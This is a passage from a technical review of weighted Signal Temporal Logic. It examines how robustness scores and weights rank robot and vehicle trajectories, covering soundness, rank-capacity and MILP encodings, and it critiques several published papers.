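Lowering σ from 1 to 0.1 corrects the sign in the second row, but the third row shows the same failure at a tenth of the size. For any fixed σ, some small violations get a positive score. The fourth row shows that equal weights don't prevent this. The last row repeats the first with margins in centimetres instead of metres. The signal is the same, but the sign of the score changes because σ effectively has the same units as the margins. Yan and Julius set σ to 1 in their experiment.

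The rule's other defect, that improving one clause can lower the average, also appears at small margins. With σ = 1, equal weights and one clause's margin at 0, raising the other's margin from 1 to 2 lowers the average from 0.269 to 0.238.

Averages can also reject signals that satisfy the formula. Li, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Signal Temporal Logic through Neural Network for Interpretable Classification*, take the signal 2, 1.1, 1, 0, −1 and the formula "eventually[1,4] (s > 1)". The plain score is 0.1, from step 1, but a similar average gives −0.202. Their replacement first rescales the values so that the largest has size h, and then averages them. It is sound if

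h · e^(βh) > l / (e · β),

where β plays the part of 1/σ and the signal has l + 1 values. In the example, it gives 0.073. Their weights are only 0 or 1 and mark which steps or clauses belong to the formula. However, the proof needs only non-negative weights, at least one of them positive, so the same method could carry graded preferences.

*Neuro-symbolic Models for Interpretable Time Series Classification using Temporal Logic Description* (Yan, Ma and colleagues, 2022) uses scores between 0 and 1, where a predicate is true from 0.5 upwards. It scores a conjunction as β − Σ w̄ᵢ(1 − pᵢ), clipped to between 0 and 1, where pᵢ is a clause's score and the network learns β. This score never falls when a clause's score rises, but it isn't sound either. With two equally weighted clauses, a signal that barely satisfies both, at 0.51 each, has 0.49 subtracted from β. A signal that fails one clause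 at 0.4 and satisfies the other at 0.9 has only 0.35 subtracted. The second signal violates the conjunction but scores at least as high as the first for every β, so no threshold can separate true from false.

### Smoothing and one-sided soundness

Smoothing can break soundness even without weights. A common substitute for the maximum of m numbers is (1/β) · ln Σ e^(βzᵢ), which exceeds the true maximum by up to ln(m)/β. Suppose a signal falls short of an "eventually" requirement by 0.3 at each of 100 steps. With β = 10, the smoothed score is −0.3 + 0.46 = +0.16. In simulations of a wheeled robot and a robot arm, Damera and colleagues found positive smoothed scores on trajectories that violated the formula. When they required this score to be positive in an optimisation for the wheeled robot, the solver returned a trajectory that violated the formula.

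The paper's own smooth score never exceeds the plain one, so a positive value guarantees that the signal satisfies the formula. This property is called soundness, but a satisfying signal can still get a negative score. With the smoothing parameter γ at 0.4, a signal that satisfies both clauses of an "and" by 0.05 scores −0.05. A signal with clauses at −0.01 and 5 violates the "and" but scores −0.01, so it ranks higher. A one-sided score is safe as a constraint on a controller, but it doesn't guarantee that satisfying signals outrank violating ones.

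When Karagulle and colleagues learn weights by gradient descent, they replace the minimum and maximum with soft versions. They set the sharpness parameter to 10¹⁰, which makes the approximation error negligible, and warn that lowering it may compromise soundness.

### Only ratios matter for ranking

Under the multiplying rule, scaling all the weights on the outermost operator by 10 scales every score by 10, so the order of the signals does not change. Karagulle and colleagues use this to limit the search for weights. If any positive weights reproduce a set of preferences, some weights no larger than 1 do too.

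The procedure starts with the innermost operator. In the earlier example, "eventually (−s₁ ≥ 0 and s₂ ≥ 0)", this is the "and", which had weights 1 and 2, while the time steps had weights 1.5, 0.3, 3 and 1.2. Dividing the "and" weights by 2 gives 0.5 and 1, and doubling the time weights to 3, 0.6, 6 and 2.4 keeps the score at 6. The final step divides the time weights by 6, which gives 0.5, 0.1, 1 and 0.4. This lowers the score from 6 to 1 and divides every other signal's score by 6 too.

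Karagulle and colleagues (2025) cite this result for any range of weights from a₁ to a₂, including ranges where a₁ is above zero, but it doesn't hold for all of them. For a plain "and" of two predicates, weights between 0.1 and 1 have a ratio of at most 10, so they can't reproduce a preference that needs a ratio of 100.

Keeping the weights at or below 1 also means that a positive weighted score again gives a margin for error. If a weighted margin is at least some positive c, the raw margin is also at least c, so the plain score is at least as large as the weighted one. In the example, the original weighted score of 6 overstated the plain score of 2, while the rescaled score of 1 is a cautious estimate.

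The overall size of the weights does matter when a controller subtracts a control cost from the robustness score. In the earlier example with λ = 0.1, the less robust plan had the lower control cost and scored higher, 0.2 to 0. If the designer multiplies every robustness score by ten, that plan scores lower, 5.6 to 9. Ranking the requirements doesn't set this scale, so someone still has to choose λ.

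### Base weights and units

Under the multiplying rule, the weights affect the score only through the base weights, which are the products of all the weights above each predicate at each time step. Two sets of weights with the same base weights therefore produce the same score for any given signal.

On the two-lane road, each path has one clause weight and one time weight. The 27 weights produce only 24 base weights, and only their 23 ratios affect the ranking, since a common factor doesn't change it. The clause weights are redundant because doubling the weight on the blocked area has the same effect as doubling its eight time weights. Saying "the blocked area has weight 2" therefore means little unless the time weights are fixed too, for example by scaling the largest one in each clause to 1.

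Base weights cannot always vary independently. In the formula "always[0,1] (x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0)", an example from the 2026 paper by Karagulle and colleagues, two time weights and two clause weights produce four base weights. The ratio between the weights on y and x must be the same at both steps, so the base weights cannot be 10 and 10 at step 0 and 10 and 12.5 at step 1.

Units affect the score in the same way as base weights. If a car is 0.5 metres clear of an obstacle and 1 metre per second under the speed limit, recording distances in centimetres has the same effect as a weight of 100 on the obstacle clause, so the speed clause then sets the score. Recording speeds in centimetres per second as well cancels the effect.

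Engineers call this the scale problem in falsification, the search for inputs that make a system break its requirements. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2019) gives the example of a rule that a car's speed must exceed 20 whenever its engine turns at over 4,000 revolutions per minute (rpm). At 3,000 rpm, the engine margin is 1,000, far larger than any realistic speed margin. The score therefore gives the search almost no information about speed until the engine approaches 4,000 rpm.

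*Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) has a similar rule, "always[0,10] speed below 50, or eventually[0,30] engine above 2,700 rpm", where speed can reach 120 and engine speed 4,800 rpm. A car that never exceeds a speed of 5 scores 45, close to the highest speed margin of 50. A car that peaks at a speed of 49 and 2,760 rpm scores 60, although it clears the engine threshold by only about 2%. The proposed remedy is to report each score with the range of the predicate that produced it.

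*Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (2026) recommends another remedy, which is to use known operating limits to divide out the units. Karagulle and colleagues do something similar with Formula 1 data, using each year's smallest and largest values to scale signals and thresholds to between 0 and 1. This scaling still amounts to setting weights, but the range of the data determines them. A margin of 2 seconds becomes 0.2 on a range of 10 seconds and 0.02 on a range of 100, so one very slow lap can shrink every lap-time margin for that year. Since each year has its own range, a single set of weights can't correct this for every year.

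However, a choice of units can't replace every weight. It can't replace time weights, because units don't change from one step to the next. It also can't replace separate weights on a predicate that appears in two clauses. Nor can fixed units reproduce the normalised rule, because its factor on a clause can change when the clause fails.

### Wrong formulas and unavoidable violations

Soundness guarantees only that the score agrees with the formula, which may not express what the designer meant. The stop-sign formula may be an example. Karagulle and colleagues describe the rule as stopping before the sign, but the printed condition is x − x_stop ≥ 0. If positions increase along the road, as they do in the paper's pedestrian-crossing formula, a car that stops at or beyond the sign satisfies this condition, and no positive weights would make the formula reject it for running past the sign. The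 condition may be a misprint, or the paper may measure position differently here, but the soundness proof holds either way.

Soundness also doesn't determine which rule to break when no trajectory satisfies them all. On the two-lane road, every option has a negative score, and their order depends entirely on the margins and the weights. If the weights were learned from comparisons between trajectories that satisfy every rule, that order can be the opposite of what the user wants. Suppose a passenger cares more about keeping clear of cyclists than about staying well inside the lane, and both rules hold in every trajectory the passenger compares. Under the multiplying rule, the score is the smaller of the two weighted margins, so the learned weights might be 0.2 for the cyclist clause and 1 for the lane clause. Later, the car has to break one of the two rules by half a metre. Coming too close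 to the cyclist scores −0.1 and leaving the lane scores −0.5, so the controller passes too close to the cyclist.

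## How many different choices the weights can justify

Positive weights cannot rank a violating trajectory above a satisfying one. But in practice, a designer mostly compares trajectories that all satisfy the formula or all violate it, and the weights can change the order within such a group. If almost any trajectory in the group ranks first under some choice of weights, then finding weights that favor a controller's trajectory is only weak evidence that the controller is good.

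### Weights that put a chosen trajectory first

If a trajectory c has positive margins r₁, …, r_N on the clauses of an "and", and no other available trajectory beats it on every clause, then the weights wᵢ = 1/rᵢ make c optimal under the multiplying rule.

With these weights, c scores rᵢ/rᵢ = 1 on each clause, so its overall score is 1. Any other trajectory has a margin no larger than rᵢ on at least one clause i. It scores at most 1 on that clause, so its minimum over all clauses is also at most 1.

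A trajectory with different margins can tie with c at 1, but not if c is *Pareto optimal*, which means that no trajectory is at least as good on every clause and better on one. Every trajectory with different margins then has a smaller margin than c on at least one clause, so it scores below 1.

In the 6-metre corridor from earlier, the drone has 3 metres of spare margin to divide between the left wall, where people work, and the right. Moving away from one wall means moving towards the other, so no position is better than another on both clauses. Suppose the drone already flies 2 metres from the people, with 0.5 metres to spare on the left and 2.5 on the right. If the designer sets each weight to 1 divided by the spare margin, giving 1/0.5 = 2 on the left and 1/2.5 = 0.4 on the right, an optimiser will return exactly that position. Weights chosen this way can justify any position with some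 margin on both sides.

Researchers in multi-objective optimisation, the study of choices between conflicting objectives, call this method weighted Tchebycheff (or Chebyshev) scalarisation. It reduces several objectives to one number by comparing each with a reference value. *Random Hypervolume Scalarizations for Provable Multi-Objective Black Box Optimization* (2020) defines the score to maximise as the minimum of λᵢ(yᵢ − zᵢ), where the yᵢ are the objectives, the zᵢ the reference values and the λᵢ the weights. When every zᵢ is zero, this is the multiplying rule for "and".

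The result about weights is standard too. Emmerich and Deutz (2018), in *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization*, state that any given Pareto-optimal point is the best one for some choice of weights, provided that it lies on the same side of the reference point in every objective, which here means that all its margins are positive. Kaya and Maurer (2023), in *Optimization Over the Pareto Front of Nonconvex Multi-objective Optimal Control Problems*, give a version for controlled systems, in which a trajectory is optimal for some positive weights if and only if no other trajectory improves every objective.

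Kaya and Maurer use the weights only to index the available trade-offs. They search over the weights for the trajectory that does best on a separate "master" objective, which expresses the decision maker's wishes. In wSTL, the weights themselves are supposed to express those wishes, but the mathematics doesn't justify reading them that way. *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement* (Wu and Lyu, 2026) instead approximates the set of trade-offs directly, so that engineers can see what they would lose with each option.

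### A weight for every time step

Time weights under an "always" operator make each step a separate objective. The car in the first example had margins of 4, 2, 1, 3, 6 and 9 under its speed limit of 10. A second car that drives at a constant 5 has a margin of 5 at every step, so its plain score is 5, compared with 1 for the first car.

If the time weights are changed to 1/4, 1/2, 1, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/9, the first car scores 1 and the second scores 5/9, or about 0.56. The second car's score is now set by the last step, where the first car was slower. To beat the first car under these weights, another car would have to be slower than it at all six steps.

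Each added step makes it harder for one candidate to beat another on every objective. *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues, 2021) calculates that if m objectives are independent, the chance that one of two random candidates beats the other on all of them is 1/2^(m−1). The paper also counts Pareto-optimal solutions in randomly generated test problems with 1,024 candidates each. Fewer than 5% of the candidates were Pareto optimal with two objectives, about half with seven, and more than 99% with 20.

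The two driving rules on the two-lane road cover eight steps each, which gives 16 objectives. If the objectives were independent, one of two trajectories would beat the other on all 16 about once in 33,000 comparisons. In real trajectories they are positively correlated, since a car that is slow at one step is probably slow at the next, and this makes it more likely that one trajectory beats the other on every objective. Assuming independence therefore exaggerates how rare this is, but it still becomes rarer as objectives are added.

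Starting all trajectories in the same state has the opposite effect. They have the same margins at step 0, so none can beat another on *every* margin. The weights 1/rᵢ then make any satisfying trajectory at least tie for the best score, even if another one is better at every later step, and an optimiser might return either. Emmerich and Deutz describe a standard remedy, adding a small multiple of the sum of all objectives, but the multiplying rule has no such term.

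The construction also depends on how the formula is written, because it needs a separate base weight for each predicate at each step. "Always x ≥ 0, and always y ≥ 0" provides these weights, but "always (x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0)" shares its clause weights across steps, so the weights 1/rᵢ may be impossible to obtain.

Time weights and clause weights can justify far fewer choices for "or" and "eventually". The weighted score is a maximum, so a trajectory can rank first only if it has the largest margin on at least one alternative or at one time step, which excludes a compromise that is second best everywhere.

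### When every trajectory breaks the formula

On the two-lane road, no trajectory satisfies all the clauses, but a similar construction works. It gives each clause that c breaks the weight 1/|rᵢ| and every other clause a very large weight. Among finitely many violating trajectories, c then has the best score unless another trajectory does better than c on every clause c breaks and breaks no others.

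Suppose driving through takes the car 1 metre into the blocked area, going around takes it 2 metres out of its lane, and waiting leaves it 10 metres short of the goal. Each option violates a different clause, so for each option there is a choice of weights that ranks it first.

| Weights on goal, blocked area, lane | Drive through | Go around | Wait | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | −1 | −2 | −10 | Drive through |
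| 1, 10, 1 | −10 | −2 | −10 | Go around |
| 0.01, 1, 1 | −1 | −2 | −0.1 | Wait |

The normalised rule gives the same order in every row, because it multiplies each violation by its weight's share of the total. A designer who wants the car to hit the obstruction could therefore use the example that motivated wSTL equally well. The designer expresses the intent by choosing 1, 10, 1 over the other two rows, and has to justify that choice by something other than the resulting trajectory.

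### Rules that allow less

Among satisfying trajectories, the normalised rule allows a narrower range of factors. With N clauses, the factors 1 − w̄ᵢ are each below 1 and add up to N − 1. When there are only two clauses, the factors can still have any ratio, so the construction works as before. With three clauses, it works only if each 1/rᵢ is smaller than the sum of the other two.

For example, suppose three trajectories have margins (1, 10, 10), (2, 11, 9) and (2, 9, 11). None has larger margins than another on every clause. Under the multiplying rule, the weights 1, 0.1 and 0.1 give them scores of 1, 0.9 and 0.9, so (1, 10, 10) ranks first.

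Under the normalised rule, the choice with a first margin of 1 never has the highest score. Its score is below 1, because the factor on that margin is below 1. For (2, 11, 9) to score no higher, the factor on the third clause would have to be below 1/9, and for (2, 9, 11) to score no higher, the factor on the second clause would have to be below 1/9. These can't both be true, because the three factors add up to 2 and the first is below 1, so the other two add up to more than 1.

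Weighted sums are also more restrictive because, as Emmerich and Deutz show, they can miss compromises where the trade-off curve bends inwards. This applies to the weighted AGM score, which adds up weighted violations when the formula fails. Suppose one trajectory breaks only clause A, by 4, another breaks only clause B, by 4, and a compromise breaks both by 2.5. The compromise scores −2.5 however the weight is divided between the clauses, while the better of the other two always scores at least −2. The multiplying rule with equal weights picks the compromise, which scores −2.5 while the other two each score −4.

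A straight trade-off line, like the one in the corridor, is the borderline case. *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (2026) shows that a weighted sum can select interior points of such a line at only one pair of weights, where all of them are equally good. This is why the AGM drone put the entire shortfall on one side.

### What no weights can justify

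Besides soundness, the multiplying rule has a second limit. Whatever the weights, a trajectory can't rank first if another has a larger value for every margin, because raising every margin raises every product, and so raises any minimum or maximum of those products.

A car that drives at 5, 7, 8, 6, 3 and 0 has a better margin on the speed limit at every step than the car in the earlier example, so no choice of time weights on the limit can rank the original car higher. A designer might still prefer the original because it gets further. In that case the formula is missing a requirement, since it covers only the speed limit. If the designer adds a clause about progress, the original car is no longer worse on every margin. But each such clause also adds another objective to weight, so more trajectories can rank first under some choice of weights.

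### From the winner to the whole order

A system that learns from people's preferences has to reproduce an order among many trajectories, which is harder than finding the single best one that a controller needs. Karagulle, Cardona, Ozay and Vasile study this problem in *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank*, using the multiplying rule. They call a formula *rank-realizable* over a set of signals if changing its weights alone can produce every possible strict order of the set. The formula's *rank-capacity* is the size of the largest set for which this holds. Rank-capacity resembles VC dimension, which measures how many points a classifier can label in every possible way, but they note that results about VC dimension do not carry over.

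Their example is "x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0" at a single time step, with four signals (x, y):

- s₁ = (8, 1/8)
- s₂ = (2, 1/2)
- s₃ = (1/2, 2)
- s₄ = (1/8, 8)

All four are Pareto optimal, so each can come first. Only the ratio of the two weights affects the order, which changes as follows.

| Weight on y divided by weight on x | Order, best first |
|---|---|
| below 1/16 | s₄, s₃, s₂, s₁ |
| 1/16 to 1/4 | s₃, s₄, s₂, s₁ |
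| 1/4 to 1 | s₃, s₂, s₄, s₁ |
| 1 to 4 | s₂, s₃, s₁, s₄ |
| 4 to 16 | s₂, s₁, s₃, s₄ |
| above 16 | s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄ |

The paper counts 7 of the 24 possible orders, but there are only 6. Its list includes two that cannot occur and omits the one in the third row of this table. Under this formula, four signals can have at most 7 orders, because they form six pairs and each pair changes places at most once as the ratio rises. Here two pairs change places at the same ratio, 1. If the x of s₄ were 1/5 instead of 1/8, they would change places at different ratios, and there would be 7 orders.

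By the same count, the formula can produce at most 4 of the 6 possible orders of three signals, so its rank-capacity is 2. For 12 signals, it can produce at most 67 of the 479,001,600 orders.

Joining the formula to itself with "or" gives "(x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0) or (x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0)", which has the same meaning. But each copy has its own weights, so all 24 orders become possible. For instance, weights of 6.4 on x and 0.3 on y in one copy, and 0.35 on x and 7.2 on y in the other, produce the order s₁, s₄, s₂, s₃, which is impossible with a single copy.

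| Signal | min(6.4x, 0.3y) | min(0.35x, 7.2y) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| s₂ | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| s₃ | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| s₄ | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.80 |

The weight 7.2 sets the score of s₁, 0.35 that of s₂, 0.3 that of s₃ and 6.4 that of s₄. A slight change to one weight changes only the corresponding signal's score.

Joining the copies with "and" adds the same number of weights but no flexibility. The score is then a minimum of minimums, so only the smaller of the two weights on x affects it, and likewise for y. The number of weights in a formula is therefore a poor guide to its flexibility.

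### A test for rank-realizability

Checking every order of 12 signals would mean solving for weights 479 million times. Karagulle and colleagues look instead for one set of weights from which all the orders are within reach. They define a signal's *critical path* as the route from the outermost operator down to the predicate, at one time step, that sets the signal's score. Their condition asks for weights such that:

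- every signal scores exactly 1;
- each signal has only one critical path;
- no two signals have the same critical path;
- the formula's own weights can produce the base weights required.

In the four-signal example, weights of 8 and ½ in one copy and ½ and 8 in the other meet this condition. Small changes to the four critical weights can then put the signals in any order.

A mixed-integer linear program searches for such weights. For each signal, binary variables record whether a weighted predicate is at most 1 and whether it is at least 1. If both hold, the predicate equals 1 and is critical. The program allows each predicate at each time to be critical for at most one signal, and maximises the gap between 1 and all the non-critical values. A positive gap certifies the set. Base weights are products, so the program uses their logarithms, which are sums, to keep the constraints linear.

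A formula that fails the test might still produce every order. The test looks for a single point in the weight space where all the scores meet, with a separate critical path for each signal, but a formula could produce its orders in different parts of that space without having such a point. The test also cannot certify more signals than the formula has predicates at separate time steps, even if the true capacity is higher. Karagulle and colleagues accept these limits to get a problem that a solver can handle.

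The proof that the condition is sufficient also has a gap, because it assumes that each critical base weight can change on its own. A counterexample uses the formula "always[0,1] (x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0)" and four signals, each with a margin of 1 in a different place (x or y, at step 0 or 1) and 2 in the other three. With all weights at 1, these signals meet the whole condition. But because the clause weights are shared, the base weights for x at step 0 and y at step 1 always have the same product as those for y at step 0 and x at step 1. No weights can therefore rank the two signals with low margins for x at step 0 and y at step 1 above both of the others. The certificate is safe when every predicate has its own weight at every step, as in the earlier four-signal example.

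### The same requirement written differently

Karagulle and colleagues also obtained lower bounds on rank-capacity by searching for signals that a formula could rank in every order. They started with two formulas: "s₁ ≥ 0 or s₂ ≥ 0", where s₁ and s₂ are now two quantities in one signal, and the same formula with "always[0,T]" in front. Then they joined copies of each formula. In the table, φ is the starting formula, and a dash marks a combination they did not report.

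| Formula | No "always" | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| φ or φ | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| φ and φ | 4 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| (φ or φ) and (φ or φ) | 4 | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| φ or φ or φ or φ | – | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| (φ and φ) and (φ and φ) | 8 | – | – | – |
| two copies of row four, joined by "or" | 6 | – | – | – |

All the formulas in a column have the same meaning. Without "always", adding an "or" to a formula that is already an "or" doesn't raise the bound, since only the larger weight on each predicate counts. An "and" between the copies keeps their weights separate and doubles the bound. The last formula has 16 predicates but a bound of only 6, while a formula with 8 predicates has a bound of 8. Each search had a one-hour limit, so the last formula's true capacity may be higher. The columns with "always" also depend on the assumption about base weights.

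The Tchebycheff construction uses weighted copies of an "and" formula to rank n trajectories in any chosen order, provided that each trajectory has a positive margin on every clause and none is at least as good as another on all clauses. It joins n copies of the formula with "or" and assigns copy j a positive number aⱼ. Each clause weight in copy j is aⱼ divided by trajectory j's margin on that clause. Trajectory j then scores aⱼ in its own copy. In any other copy k, it scores aₖ times some number below 1, because it falls short of trajectory k on at least one clause. If the numbers a₁, …, aₙ are close enough together, each trajectory's own copy determines its overall score, so the trajectories rank in the order of the a's.

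So a designer can reproduce any ranking of such trajectories without changing what the formula requires. Few people would write the same requirement 12 times, but smaller differences in how a formula is written also matter. For example, putting one "always" around two clauses is logically equivalent to putting an "always" on each, but the two versions can give the person who sets the weights different amounts of freedom.

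### Twelve trajectories and a capacity of 45

The 2026 paper also applies the test to a robot. The robot starts at (1, 1), has to visit region A or B within 10 seconds, and then reach region C within the next 10 seconds and stay there. It must also avoid an unsafe square and remain inside a 10-by-10 area. Karagulle and colleagues used randomly drawn weights to generate 12 trajectories that satisfy these requirements.

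The test failed on these 12, while the search for lower bounds found that the formula's rank-capacity is at least 45. These results are compatible because rank-capacity requires only that some suitable set of signals exists, and the solver could construct signals that no robot could follow. The 12 real trajectories share a starting point and pass through similar positions, so changing the weights has much less effect on how they compare. If two trajectories have only positive margins and their corresponding margins are within 1% of each other, their scores are also within 1% for any weights.

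The largest set of signals the solver could handle within an hour had 45 signals, so the true capacity could be higher. The figure also depends on the assumption that the base weights are independent. The formula has dozens of weights, so 45 independent adjustments are plausible, but the published proof doesn't establish that they are possible.

### How much a good fit proves

A high rank-capacity helps a designer who wants to serve many users. Users may rank lawful trajectories in ways nobody anticipated, and a formula that allows only 67 orders of 12 trajectories will misrepresent most of those rankings. If a formula is rank-realizable, then for any consistent ranking a user gives, some choice of weights matches it.

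That guarantee also makes a successful fit weak evidence. A formula that can produce every order of 12 trajectories will fit a passenger's sincere ranking, the same ranking shuffled at random, and the ranking implied by whatever controller the company already uses. A perfect fit by the two-clause formula would be much stronger evidence. That formula can produce at most 67 of the 479 million orders, so it would fit a random ranking less than once in seven million tries.

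The number that matters here is the share of possible rankings that the formula can produce for the trajectories actually compared. Neither the capacity of 45 nor the failed test gives this share. Checking every ranking is impractical, but a designer can estimate the share by drawing a few hundred random rankings and trying to find weights that produce each one. If such weights exist for most of them, the formula could fit almost any preferences the user stated.

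A stronger check is to test the weights on trajectories that were not used to set them, since weights that express a preference should rank those too. The weights that Karagulle and colleagues fit to Formula 1 data need the same check, because overfitting can show up only in races left out of the fit. In the corridor example, the designer could keep the weights at 2 and 0.4 and widen the corridor to 10 metres, which raises the spare margin from 3 metres to 7. The weights would give the left side one sixth of that margin, about 1.2 metres, and put the drone 2.7 metres from the people. The designer could then test the weights by judging whether that position is right, since nobody chose them to produce it.

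## Simulated controllers with weights set by hand

Published simulations of weighted controllers rarely test the weights on a new layout. Researchers usually pick weights that match a stated preference, run the optimiser and plot the path it returns. Such a run can confirm that a weight changes the controller's behaviour in the intended direction, but it provides less evidence about the size of the effect.

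### A tie between two regions

Mehdipour and colleagues simulated a robot that had to visit region A or B and then C, a task Karagulle and colleagues later used to study rank-capacity. A gradient-based optimiser maximised a smoothed version of the normalised score minus 0.05 times the control cost. The robot went through A when A had a weight of 2 and B had a weight of 1, and through B when the weights were swapped. Each run took about 1.2 seconds.

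The layout, including C and the unsafe square, is symmetrical about the robot's initial line of travel. With equal weights, every route through A has a twin through B with the same score and the same cost, so a weight ratio of 1.01 would settle the choice as well as a ratio of 2. The experiment used only ratios of 2:1 and 1:2 and did not include a run with equal weights. It shows that the weight can break a tie, but not how much worse a route the robot would take to reach the region the designer prefers.

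That depends on λ, the penalty per unit of control effort, and on details of the scoring. Suppose the robot passes through the middle of a region, with a margin of 1. If the normalised rule applies to the "or" and to the outer "and" of four clauses, visiting A scores ½ and visiting B scores ¼. At λ = 0.05, that difference offsets 5 units of control effort. The whole trip takes about 4.3 units at constant speed, so the robot would choose A even if that route took twice the effort. But if the rule also spreads equal time weights over the ten steps allowed for the visit, both scores shrink to a tenth, even though the designer still specifies that A matters twice as much as B. A route through B would then win by saving just over 0.5 units, about 12% of the trip.

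### Writing the weights into a MILP

In 2023, Cardona, Kamale and Vasile published a mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) encoding of wSTL for finding globally optimal plans. Cardona Calderon's doctoral thesis, *Formal Methods for Multi-Robot Systems* (2025), compares it with a newer "disjunction-centric" encoding that needs fewer variables.

The older encoding gives each part of the formula two variables: z, which is 1 if the part holds and 0 if not, and ρ, its weighted score. For a predicate "s is at least π", the constraints make ρ at most s − π when z is 1. For an "and" of N clauses with factors p₁, …, p_N, they are:

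- ρ ≤ pᵢρᵢ for every clause i
- z ≤ zᵢ for every clause i
- z ≥ 1 − N + (z₁ + … + z_N)

The first line keeps the score ρ at or below every weighted clause score. The optimiser pushes ρ up until it equals the smallest of these scores. The other two lines make z equal to 1 exactly when every clause holds.

An "or" needs one more variable per alternative, a selector cᵢ that is 0 or 1, and a constant M larger than any score:

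- ρ ≤ pᵢρᵢ + M(1 − cᵢ) for every alternative i
- cᵢ ≤ zᵢ for every alternative i
- c₁ + … + c_N ≥ z
- zᵢ ≤ z for every alternative i, and z ≤ z₁ + … + z_N

Alternative i limits the score only when cᵢ is 1, because the large constant removes the limit when cᵢ is 0. The solver must select at least one alternative that holds, and selecting the one with the highest weighted score gives the best result.

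Finally, the encoding requires z = 1 and ρ ≥ 0 for the whole formula. A failing part can't set the score of a formula that holds, so the thesis can use the normalised rule with constant factors, 1 − w̄ᵢ for "and" and w̄ᵢ for "or". Because of the same requirement, the encoding returns no plan for the two-lane road.

### Which way the encoded weights push

The constraints multiply each score by a number the designer supplies, so the same program can implement either the normalised rule or the multiplying rule. Cardona Calderon's thesis defines the normalised rule, but one of its examples gives a score of 0.27, which is the margin of 1 multiplied by the raw weights 3, 0.9 and 0.1. The normalised rule would give 0.08.

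In a further reversal, the newer encoding as printed divides the margin of a clause by its factor pᵢ, where the older one multiplies. An "and" no longer has its own constraints. Its clauses share its z, and the printed algorithm sets the score of clause i to pᵢρ. A predicate with margin rᵢ then requires rᵢ ≥ pᵢρ, so ρ can be at most rᵢ/pᵢ, whereas the older encoding limits it to pᵢrᵢ.

In the earlier corridor, with weights of 2 and 1, the older encoding gives the people's side 2 of the 3 spare metres, as the normalised rule requires. The newer encoding, given the same factors, would give it 1. The thesis reports no discernible difference between the two encodings' solutions, so the code may differ from the printed algorithm. The synthesis example that follows this remark couldn't reveal such a difference, because the weights within each "and" and each "always" are equal.

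In that example, the system has two state variables, x and y, each between −9 and 9. The formula requires x to be at least 3 during steps 3 to 5, and y to be either at least 2 or at most −4 during steps 9 and 10. The first option for y allows a margin of up to 7 and the second up to 5. The unweighted controller chose the first because of its larger margin. With a weight of 0.2 on the first option and 4 on the second, the controller chose the second despite its smaller margin.

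A ratio of 20 was far higher than necessary for the "or", since any ratio above 7/5 makes the second option's best score larger. The thesis includes no tests of other weights on this problem. When the objective also included control effort and distance from zero, the controller used less than the full margin of 5. Raw weights would have this effect because a margin of 1.5 on y, multiplied by the weight of 4, already equals 6, the best possible margin on x, so a wider margin on y would add nothing to the score. The weight decided which option the controller took, but it also reduced the benefit of satisfying that option by a wide margin.

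### Varying one weight at a time

Cardona Calderon also tested a range of weights for a robot that has to reach a goal while avoiding three obstacles. The thesis varies the weight on one obstacle over 20 values from 0 to 1 and keeps every other weight at 0.5. As the weight on an obstacle rises, the path moves away from it and closer to the other two, as expected under the normalised rule. The run with all weights at 0.5 also serves as an equal-weight comparison.

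At some weight values, the path jumps to the other side of an obstacle. A robot is outside a rectangle if it is beyond at least one of the four sides, so the requirement is an "or". A small change in weight can change which side gives the best score. Otherwise, the weights have a fairly mild effect. If the robot can trade clearance from one obstacle for clearance from another, the normalised rule divides the clearance in a ratio of 2:3 at one end of the range and 4:3 at the other. A slight adjustment to a weight may therefore barely change the path or produce a completely different route.

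In another test, with one obstacle, the thesis plots five paths for different weights, and the fifth goes around the obstacle on a different side. But the first four runs limited each control input to 2 units and the fifth allowed 3, so the plot doesn't show whether the route changed because of the weights, the higher limit or both.

### What the weights cost in computing time

In the thesis's worked example, "(s₃ ≤ 0 and s₁ ≥ 0) or s₁ ≥ 3", the newer encoding reduces the number of variables from 10 to 6, not counting the two selectors both versions need. It also reduces the number of constraints from 16 to 11, counting each predicate's pair of constraints as one.

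Cardona Calderon timed the encodings on random formulas with up to 200 clauses, averaging 15 runs per setting. The unweighted versions were generally faster than the weighted ones, and the newer encoding was faster than the older one with or without weights. Replacing equal weights with random ones made little difference to the older encoding's speed. Most of the extra time therefore comes from the variables and constraints that represent the weighted scores, rather than from the values of the weights.

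A second test extended the time span to 400 steps, and the newer encoding again outperformed the older one. This test suits the newer encoding especially well because the formula contains only "and" and "always". The encoding then has a single binary variable, fixed at 1, which leaves a linear program. Formulas with many alternatives benefit less. For "eventually[0,1] μ₁ or eventually[0,1] μ₂", where μ₁ and μ₂ are predicates, the unweighted form of the newer encoding needs 6 binary variables, compared with 4 for the older encoding.

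### Partial satisfaction

In 2023, Cardona and Vasile introduced wSTL+, an extension for tasks whose clauses can't all hold. It has soft operators, which give credit for partial satisfaction, and hard operators, which don't. Cardona Calderon calls the soft operators inclusive and the hard ones exclusive.

The objective for soft operators scores each predicate at each step as 1 if it holds and 0 if it fails, instead of using its margin. An "and" takes the weighted average of its clauses' values, and an "always" averages over time in the same way. An "or" or "eventually" takes the largest weighted value, after scaling the weights so that the largest weight is 1. The controller first maximises the whole formula's value. A second optimisation then keeps the predicates that hold and maximises their smallest unweighted margin.

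In the thesis's example, a robot must be in regions B and D at the same time during steps 5 and 6, with weights of 0.5 and 1. B covers x from 5.5 to 9.5 and y from −9.5 to −5.5. D covers x from −9.5 to −5.5 and y from 5.5 to 9.5. Each region is defined by four inequalities joined by "and", some of which hold even when the robot is outside the region.

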